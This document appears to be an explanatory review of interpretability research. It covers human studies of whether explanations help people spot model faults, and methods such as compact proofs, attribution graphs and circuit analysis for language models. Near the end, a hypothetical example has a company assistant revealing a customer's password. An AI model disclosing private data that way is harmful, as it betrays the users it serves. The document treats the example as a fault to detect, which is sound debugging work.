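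The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group had no model, and the others guessed what the model would predict before seeing its prediction. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed most accurately, while those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than people who saw none. By comparison, the conditions for the heart attack network contained 51 inequalities on average.

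Researchers often test whether people can follow an explanation by asking them to work out the model's output. Participants in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), for example, had to calculate a model's output for one input and then for a slightly changed one. But someone can follow a model perfectly without noticing that its output is absurd.

### Noticing a mistaken prediction

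The last two apartments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model valued them far too highly. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One of the two apartments has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model values it at $638,000 more than an ordinary apartment with one bedroom, one bathroom and 788 square feet, because it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and subtracts only $62,000 for the smaller area.

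Anyone with the two coefficients can do this calculation. Yet participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than participants who saw only its predictions. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the model's coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the coefficients no longer significantly affected how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but had no significant effect when there was one. This supports the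 suspicion and suggests that warning people when an input is unusual is a simple remedy.

The experiments are limited evidence about debugging, because the participants were members of the public who estimated one price at a time, and nobody asked them to look for apartments that the model would get wrong. The researchers did look for such apartments when they designed the experiment. They saw the large coefficient for bathrooms, worked out which apartments the model would overvalue, and included two, one from their data and one they had made up. They say that this analysis would have been harder with a black box. The coefficients thus helped the researchers find a fault when they inspected the model, as an engineer would before release, but distracted the participants from that fault when they used the model to estimate prices, as an estate agent would every day.

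The groups that saw a model's predictions also priced a real but unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, less accurately than the group without a model. On ordinary apartments, the model helped people a great deal, and they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

### Searching an exact description for bad behaviour

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, to look for faults in rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. STL is signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red player. Each question showed the starting positions and a set of rules, and participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win.

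Suppose the rules require blue to reach the flag by step 10 and return home by step 20, but do not require it to avoid the square with the red player. Some plans that follow these rules win and others run into the red player, so the correct answer is that blue can lose. The other two answers were that the rules guarantee a win and that no plan can satisfy them. In each question, the rules determined which plans were possible, so they described the team's possible plans completely and exactly, and the question was whether any of those plans were bad.

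Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the sets of rules guaranteed a win, so a person who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win and usually wrong when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. An exact description rules out false alarms and missed faults only if the reader checks all of it.

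Participants were equally accurate, with no significant difference, whether they saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, although they preferred the text. The length of the rules, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, also made no significant difference. People who were more familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but their scores varied a lot.

Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from an experiment by Greenman and colleagues. In that experiment, students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. They were more accurate than Siu and colleagues' participants, but again had more trouble recognising sequences that violated the formula than ones that satisfied it.

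The capture-the-flag experiment had no group with an approximate description, so it doesn't show whether exactness helped or hurt. But it casts doubt on the common assumption that people can check anything written in formal logic. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than the authors. However, participants in the experiment were asked whether every permitted plan wins, which verifiers are built to answer. Perhaps a program should do the checking once people know what they want to check.

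### Finding planted bugs

Researchers measure debugging directly by planting a bug in a model, so that they know the right answer. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two versions of this test that Ribeiro and colleagues used for LIME. In one, people see a faulty model's predictions and explanations, then say whether they trust the model and what is wrong with its reasons. In the other, they choose between two models, only one of which has the bug.

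In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the breeds the model predicted, and heat maps showing which parts of each picture affected the prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The heat maps came from three attribution methods: the gradient of the output with respect to the input; SmoothGrad, which averages this gradient over many noisy copies of the input; and integrated gradients.

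| Model | Slope at the input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These are median ratings. The testers rejected the model trained with wrong labels, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. They also rejected a model whose last layer Adebayo and colleagues had reset to random weights, and one that had to classify breeds it had never seen, again because of the predicted labels. The heat maps contributed little to any of these decisions. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may rely less on labels when they cannot tell the right answer themselves.

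A model that relies on the background of a picture is harder to catch from its predicted labels, because they can still be correct, so heat maps should be most useful here. In a separate test on pictures of birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the heat maps highlighted the misleading background. Most testers noticed that the heat maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. The testers never rated models without heat maps, so it is unclear how they would have rated this one without them.

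Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment with such a control group in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned some participants that the model might rely on a misleading signal and told the others nothing. Besides SmoothGrad heat maps, they tested TCAV, which scores how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, and influence functions, which rank the training images that affected a prediction most.

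| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, because no unwarned group clearly rejected the faulty model. The medians are slightly more favourable. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, while people without explanations gave both models a 4. The explanations apparently caused some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a release. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV can test only for concepts that someone has thought of, a limitation it shares with verifiers.

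The computational part of the same paper helps explain these results. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to estimate the age of a hand from X-rays, and added a hospital tag to all the training images of one age group. A model trained on these images learned to predict that age group whenever the tag was present. The attribution methods highlighted the tag for this model, but also for a normal model that did not use it, which is a failure of exactness that produces false alarms.

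The other problem is that an engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Even an exact explanation of such an image may show no sign of the fault, because the model may treat that image normally. The engineer would need an explanation that also covers images with the tag. A complete explanation of all possible X-rays would do that, but exact methods are far from being able to produce one.

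*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, and its subtitle states that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Adebayo and colleagues' own measurements are partly consistent with this. On X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave heat maps for the faulty model that were only weakly similar to those for the normal model. But two normal models might also have different heat maps, and an engineer usually has only one model to look at. A person looking at either model alone may therefore not see a difference that a program can measure between the two.

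### More trust and better-placed trust

Explanations are often meant to increase trust, but more trust is useful only if it is well placed, meaning that people follow the system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. An explanation that makes people follow all outputs more often, including wrong ones, increases trust without making that trust better placed.

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked 327 participants, of whom 286 gave valid responses, to label 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then labelled the same tweets while seeing a classifier's output. One classifier was 97% accurate, another 76%, and a third only 3%, because it was trained on reversed labels.

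Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw four highlighted words in each tweet. In the faithful version, these were the words that mattered most to the classifier. In the unfaithful version, Papenmeier and colleagues picked the words at random. They measured faithfulness as fidelity on a sample of tweets, meaning how often the classifier gave the same label after they deleted all the other words. It did so at least 97% of the time in the faithful version and between 72% and 77% of the time in the unfaithful version.

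In the table, "switched" refers to participants who first chose a label that differed from the classifier's output and then adopted that output. The last column shows switches to correct outputs minus switches to wrong ones, so a higher number means better-placed trust.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust | Switched to correct output | Switched to wrong output | Difference (points) |
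|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% | −4 |
| | random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% | 2 |
| | none | 3.0 | 26% | 6% | 20 |
| 76% | faithful | 2.6 | 27% | 12% | 15 |
| | random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% | 6 |
| | none | 2.6 | 33% | 11% | 22 |
| 3% | faithful | 1.9 | 17% | 7% | 10 |
| | random | 2.0 | 25% | 7% | 18 |
| | none | 2.0 | 33% | 9% | 24 |

Stated trust depended mainly on accuracy, and explanations never increased it. Fidelity made some difference: for the classifier that was 76% accurate, showing random words as the explanation significantly reduced trust, while showing faithful words did not. But at all three levels of accuracy, trust was best placed when people saw no explanation.

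With the 97% classifier, people who saw faithful explanations switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who saw no explanations. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier. The results for the 3% classifier fit that conclusion, since few people followed its wrong outputs, but this does not mean that faithful explanations are harmless with a good classifier.

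The 36% figure comes from few observations. An accurate classifier makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, and each group had about 32 people, so roughly a dozen people switched. Papenmeier and colleagues say that this measure varied a lot and needs validation. Still, the effect has a plausible cause. Faithful highlights show the words that pushed the classifier towards its answer, whereas random words give people no reason to believe it. When the answer is wrong, faithful highlights may therefore persuade people to accept it, even though they describe the model accurately.

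People's reported trust is also an unreliable guide to their behavior. Of the three groups with the 97% classifier, the one without explanations reported the most trust but was the least likely to follow a wrong output. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But both groups followed the predictions equally closely, and the difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment.

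Trust in an explanation is different from trust in a model's output. In the music experiment, most participants who received explanations high in both soundness and completeness rated them as accurate and complete. The three lowest ratings came from the group shown single-feature imitations, so people sensed that something was wrong with these explanations but could not tell what. They rated them as slightly more sound than complete, when they were actually more complete than sound.

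Exact rules also did not give people a good sense of when their own judgement was wrong. Siu and colleagues' participants were almost as confident in their incorrect answers as in their correct ones. Those familiar with formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

Information about accuracy seems to affect trust more reliably than explanations do. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed generally influenced their trust more than the model's confidence in its predictions. In an experiment by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. They trusted an accurate model significantly more than an inaccurate one, but human-like explanations had no general effect on trust.

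People can use accuracy only to judge how much to trust a system overall. Someone who knows that a classifier is right 97% of the time still doesn't know which outputs are wrong. Explanations are supposed to help with that. An exact explanation correctly shows why the model gave a particular output, but to recognise the output as wrong, people also have to know something about the case that the model got wrong.

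### Why an explanation can be true and still not help

The computational measurements in earlier sections compare an explanation with the model, while these experiments test what people do with the explanation, so their results can seem to clash. The measurements show that many approximate explanations describe the model incorrectly, which suggests that exact ones should help people a great deal. Yet people who saw all of a linear model's coefficients noticed fewer of its mistakes than people who saw none.

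To find a fault using an explanation, a person needs the explanation to show the fault and has to recognise it. Suppose approximate explanations show 60% of a model's faults and people recognise half of those, so they find 30% of all faults. Complete and exact explanations show every fault, so people who still recognised half would find 50%. But if the exact explanations were so long that people recognised only a quarter, they would find 25%, fewer than with the approximate ones. Completeness and exactness thus raise the number of faults people can find, but whether people find them depends on how readable the explanations are and how well people use them.

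None of these experiments measured this trade-off, because none asked people to find the same fault, some with an exact explanation and others with an approximate one. Kulesza and colleagues compared real decision trees with imitations but measured understanding, and Papenmeier and colleagues compared faithful words with random ones but measured trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared an exact explanation with none. Adebayo and colleagues measured whether people found faults, but only with approximate explanations.

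The participants also differed from the engineers Dethise and Canini designed their method for. Kulesza and colleagues excluded people with a background in computer science, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited members of the public. The experiments with stated dates are from 2013 to 2023, before Dethise and Canini's paper and the faster methods for sufficient explanations that followed.

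A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could train a small network on a known function, as Dethise and Canini did, and identify where it goes wrong. They could then give some engineers the exact map and others a map made from LIME or SHAP scores, and count the real faults and false alarms each group reports in an hour. The engineers should not be told beforehand what kind of fault to look for, because in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment such a warning helped people using TCAV reject the faulty model. A third group, given only the network's outputs, would show whether either map helps.

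## Attempts to obtain the two properties in language models

A small ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so a list of those pieces can describe it. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and pass the embeddings through many layers. Two types of layer in a transformer compute functions that curve everywhere instead of bending at a few places, so a transformer does not consist of linear pieces.

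One type is attention, which lets each token draw information from earlier ones. The layer uses softmax to give the tokens weights that sum to 1, then takes a weighted average of numbers computed from those tokens. The weights and the numbers both depend on the input, so the layer multiplies one function of the input by another. The other type is normalisation, which divides an embedding by a measure of its size, commonly the root mean square of its entries. For the two-number embedding (x, 1), the slope of the first output with respect to x is 1.41 at x = 0, 0.50 at x = 1 and 0.13 at x = 2, and it is not constant on any interval. A finite list of linear functions can therefore only approximate the layer.

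The model's actual inputs are discrete, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In principle, running the model on every prompt and recording the outputs would give a complete and exact description. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, far too many to run. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that provide part of what a list of pieces would.

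### Guaranteed accuracy for a tiny transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had 8,320 parameters and one attention layer with a single head (a component that computes one set of attention weights). The models were small enough to run on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, and on average they were right on 99.92% of them.

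Gross and colleagues then used their understanding of the models' inner workings to prove a lower bound on accuracy without running the models on every input. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. For 5, 20, 21 and 7, it puts about 77% of its weight on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20. Because attention takes a weighted average, they could prove a bound for all sequences by checking only those with at most three different numbers. For example, if the model is right on (5, 20, 5, 7) and (9, 20, 9, 7), it must also be right on (5, 20, 9, 7). Shorter proofs simplify the model further and assume the worst case for whatever the simplification leaves out.

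| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Simplify further | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify further, with cruder bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The crudest bounds fail because they let one number from the input take different values in different parts of the calculation, just as the unit-by-unit bounds on the example network let two units receive different values of x. Correcting most of these inconsistencies doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

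The bound of 95.3% holds over all 16.8 million input sequences and cannot overstate the model's accuracy. It doesn't show where the model fails, but its proof certifies particular sequences as correct. All the errors, about 13,000 for an average model, must therefore be among the roughly 790,000 remaining sequences, and a developer could find them by running the model on those sequences. For this task, the proof and the runs together would be complete and exact about whether each answer is right.

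It is unclear how far this approach can scale. The models lacked normalisation and layers of ordinary units, which real language models have. Gross and colleagues also found that small errors compound. When they simplified each of several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations from other methods, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

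### Exact for one prompt

Another approach keeps the full model but limits the explanation to a single prompt. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this by freezing the nonlinear parts of the calculation at their values for that prompt. For example, Swish, an activation function in some language models, multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2, the multiplier is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the multiplier there gives the function 0.88x, which matches Swish at x = 2 but not at x = 1, where it gives 0.88 and Swish gives 0.73.

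Golden freezes the corresponding factor in every activation function, normalisation layer and attention layer. The rest of the model is then linear, with one matrix for each token in the prompt. Multiplying the embeddings by their matrices and adding the results reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. Golden applied the method to models from several families, and the largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

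Golden's map is exact but holds at only one input, so changing a single token requires a new map. A linear piece of a ReLU network, by contrast, holds throughout its region. Golden's map also does not necessarily show how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. At x = 2, for example, it treats Swish as multiplication by 0.88, but the true slope is 1.09 because raising x also raises the multiplier.

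The weights also depend on which values one freezes. Suppose a layer multiplies a = 2 by b = 3. If a is frozen, b has a weight of 2 and a has none. If b is frozen, a has a weight of 3 and b has none. Both maps correctly output 6, but a reader who took the weights as measures of importance would draw opposite conclusions from the two maps.

The matrices are also too large to read. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each has about 9.4 million entries. Golden therefore extracts the directions in which a matrix has the strongest effect and translates them into tokens. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the tokens included "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". These words can suggest what the model associates with the prompt, but they lack the exactness of the full matrices.

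### Graphs with labelled errors

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the AI company Anthropic that comes closer to a readable account. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the layers of ordinary units in a language model. The second network's units, called features, are rarely active, and people can often label them, for example as "say the first letter of this word". The researchers applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using up to 30 million features for Haiku.

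When the imitation alone replaced those layers in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that make up the difference at each layer, and they freeze attention and normalisation much as Golden does. The output then matches the original exactly. An attribution graph shows how the tokens, features and error terms contributed to this output.

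The error terms are unexplained, so Ameisen and colleagues score each graph by how much depends on them. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error term. Only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt, so the graph's "replacement score" is 0.4. The "completeness score" also gives partial credit for each important node whose direct inputs are explained, even if error terms contribute further back. One example graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness.

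People cannot take in a full graph, which may have millions of connections, so the method prunes it. For one prompt about an acronym, pruning had this effect:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This kind of completeness differs from coverage of a region because the explanation covers only one prompt. A score of 0.70 means that 70% of the traced influence on that prompt's output comes from labelled parts, not that the explanation covers 70% of prompts. Even a score of 1 would not guarantee that the explanation holds for any other prompt.

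An explanation of a single prompt can also have a gap despite a high score, because the score does not count frozen attention as an error. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because the word occurred earlier, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. In another example, a request for malicious code was written with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

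The graph may also describe steps that the original model doesn't take. Ameisen and colleagues say that two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, so they test the graph by changing features and comparing the effects in both models. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies then compound from layer to layer, like the errors in the compact proofs.

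### Completeness of a circuit

Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network that perform a particular task, use "completeness" in another sense. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 124 million parameters, uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, and they judged it by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

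A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model when the rest of the model is removed. As *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* explains, this compares two overall scores, such as the average margin by which the right name outscores the wrong one. These averages can match even when individual outputs differ. For example, if the model's margin is 3 on every prompt, a circuit with a margin of 5 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half also averages 3, so it is perfectly faithful by this measure.

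A circuit is complete if it includes all the parts that the model uses for the task. If either of two heads can supply the right name alone, a circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete. Removing that head from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit fails while the model still works using the other head. A thorough check requires removing many different combinations of heads, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* notes that Wang and colleagues' tests of completeness and minimality involve searching through possible circuits.

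*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) addresses such backups by combining two kinds of experiment. The first disrupts one head at a time in an intact model. It misses two interchangeable heads, because disrupting only one of them does not change the output. The second restores one head at a time in a disrupted model, and it finds both heads because either one can repair the output. When two heads are useful only together, the first experiment finds both and the second misses them.

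When a circuit passes all these tests, the result applies only to the prompts used, and a faithfulness score on one form of prompt is a poor predictor of the score on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits found on one form of the GPT-2 task and measured their faithfulness on other forms. One circuit scored 0.07 on the two-person prompts it came from and −0.62 on prompts with three people. Another, found on three-person prompts, scored −0.85 on those and −0.03 on two-person prompts.

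A circuit for doing a task correctly does not explain the model's mistakes. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the task's prompts right, and someone looking for a fault would care most about the remaining fifth. Rare outputs pose a similar problem. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a language model can reproduce its most likely next tokens, but these do not include a harmful token that the model produces once in a thousand attempts.

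### Circuits with a proof

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) brings coverage of a region back into circuit research by requiring the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a region, not just for samples. In the example network, suppose the circuit is the unit with threshold 0.3, with the output of the unit with threshold 0.6 fixed at zero. The circuit matches the network at 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. Its error is at most 0.1 between 0.5 and 0.62, so it meets the requirement there with δ = 0.1. If the region extends to 0.7, the error reaches 0.5 and the circuit fails.

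To prove such a statement, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit next to the network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to bound the difference. Their basic algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can prove that the rest stays within the tolerance. They compared this with a version that uses samples instead of proofs. "Robust" in the table is the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

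| Images | Sampled: size / robust / time | Proven: size / robust / time |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 / 46.5% / 0.2 s | 19.2 / 100% / 50 min |
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 / 19.2% / 0.3 s | 15.8 / 100% / 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 / 27.6% / 0.1 s | 29.6 / 100% / 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 / 9.5% / 0.01 s | 6.8 / 100% / 3 min |

The proven circuits needed only up to about three more components on average, so the main drawback was the computing time. Like a fitted line with a guaranteed margin, such a circuit gives outputs that are only approximately right, but it covers the whole region and supports reliable "no" answers.

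The choice of fixed values for the removed parts also matters. When Hadad and colleagues let those parts take any value they could have over a region of inputs, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with the usual fixed values stayed within the tolerance, compared with all of the proven circuits.

Checking components one at a time does not always give the smallest circuit. Suppose a network's output is x₂ and a circuit computes it as x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. Removing only one x₁ gives the wrong output when x₁ is 1, but removing both leaves x₂, which is correct. Hadad and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm avoids this problem if the guarantee covers both the inputs and the removed parts, and if the values those parts can take meet a further condition.

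All of these experiments used image models, and Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers are still too limited for state-of-the-art models. Language raises another difficulty. The regions in these experiments were small neighbourhoods of an image, but almost no points in a neighbourhood of an embedding correspond to tokens, so a proof about that neighbourhood may not apply to any other prompt that a person could type.

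### Agreement on familiar data

Without a proof, researchers usually test a simplified model on samples. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, show how this can mislead. They trained two-layer transformers to predict which type of bracket closes next, using 200,000 sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. They then simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the four most important dimensions of the vectors from which it computes its attention weights.

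The simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing. On unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Testing only on familiar patterns would have made the simplification seem almost perfect.

A different simplification, which gave all the attention to the token with the highest weight, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model well except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. On those sequences, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. A developer who studied the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how often the original fails.

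The gap also appeared in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one attention head left 75% of the predictions for repeated names unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. More deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap, so unfamiliar inputs do not always produce one. The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger differences.

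### Looking for a fault in a language model

Suppose a company's assistant has revealed a customer's password, and a developer has the prompt. The developer can use the methods for single prompts to investigate. An attribution graph may suggest that a certain feature led to the disclosure, and the developer can test this by suppressing that feature in the real model. If the model no longer reveals the password, the feature matters for that prompt, but the developer still doesn't know whether other prompts lead to the same disclosure by another route.

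Even when nobody has seen a disclosure, none of these methods can rule one out for a full-size language model over a large set of prompts. Examining graphs for many prompts is a form of sampling, so it can easily miss a rare fault, and reading the outputs would reveal a disclosure with less work. Graphs would be more useful if they exposed a fault before anything triggered it, but by default they show only active features, and the features behind a fault that hasn't been triggered may well be inactive.

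A developer can get a definite answer by limiting the prompts to a set small enough to run in full. A template filled with two different names from a list of 100, one of 20 places and one of 20 objects gives 3.96 million prompts. A record of the model's most likely next token for each prompt is complete and exact over the template, however large the model is, but it guarantees nothing about a prompt with one extra word.

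Gross and colleagues leave proofs for transformers with normalisation and ordinary units to future work, and Hadad and colleagues did not test their circuits on language models. The completeness scores of attribution graphs measure how much influence the labelled parts account for, not how often readers find real faults. An experiment with planted faults could test whether people find more of them using graphs with higher scores.
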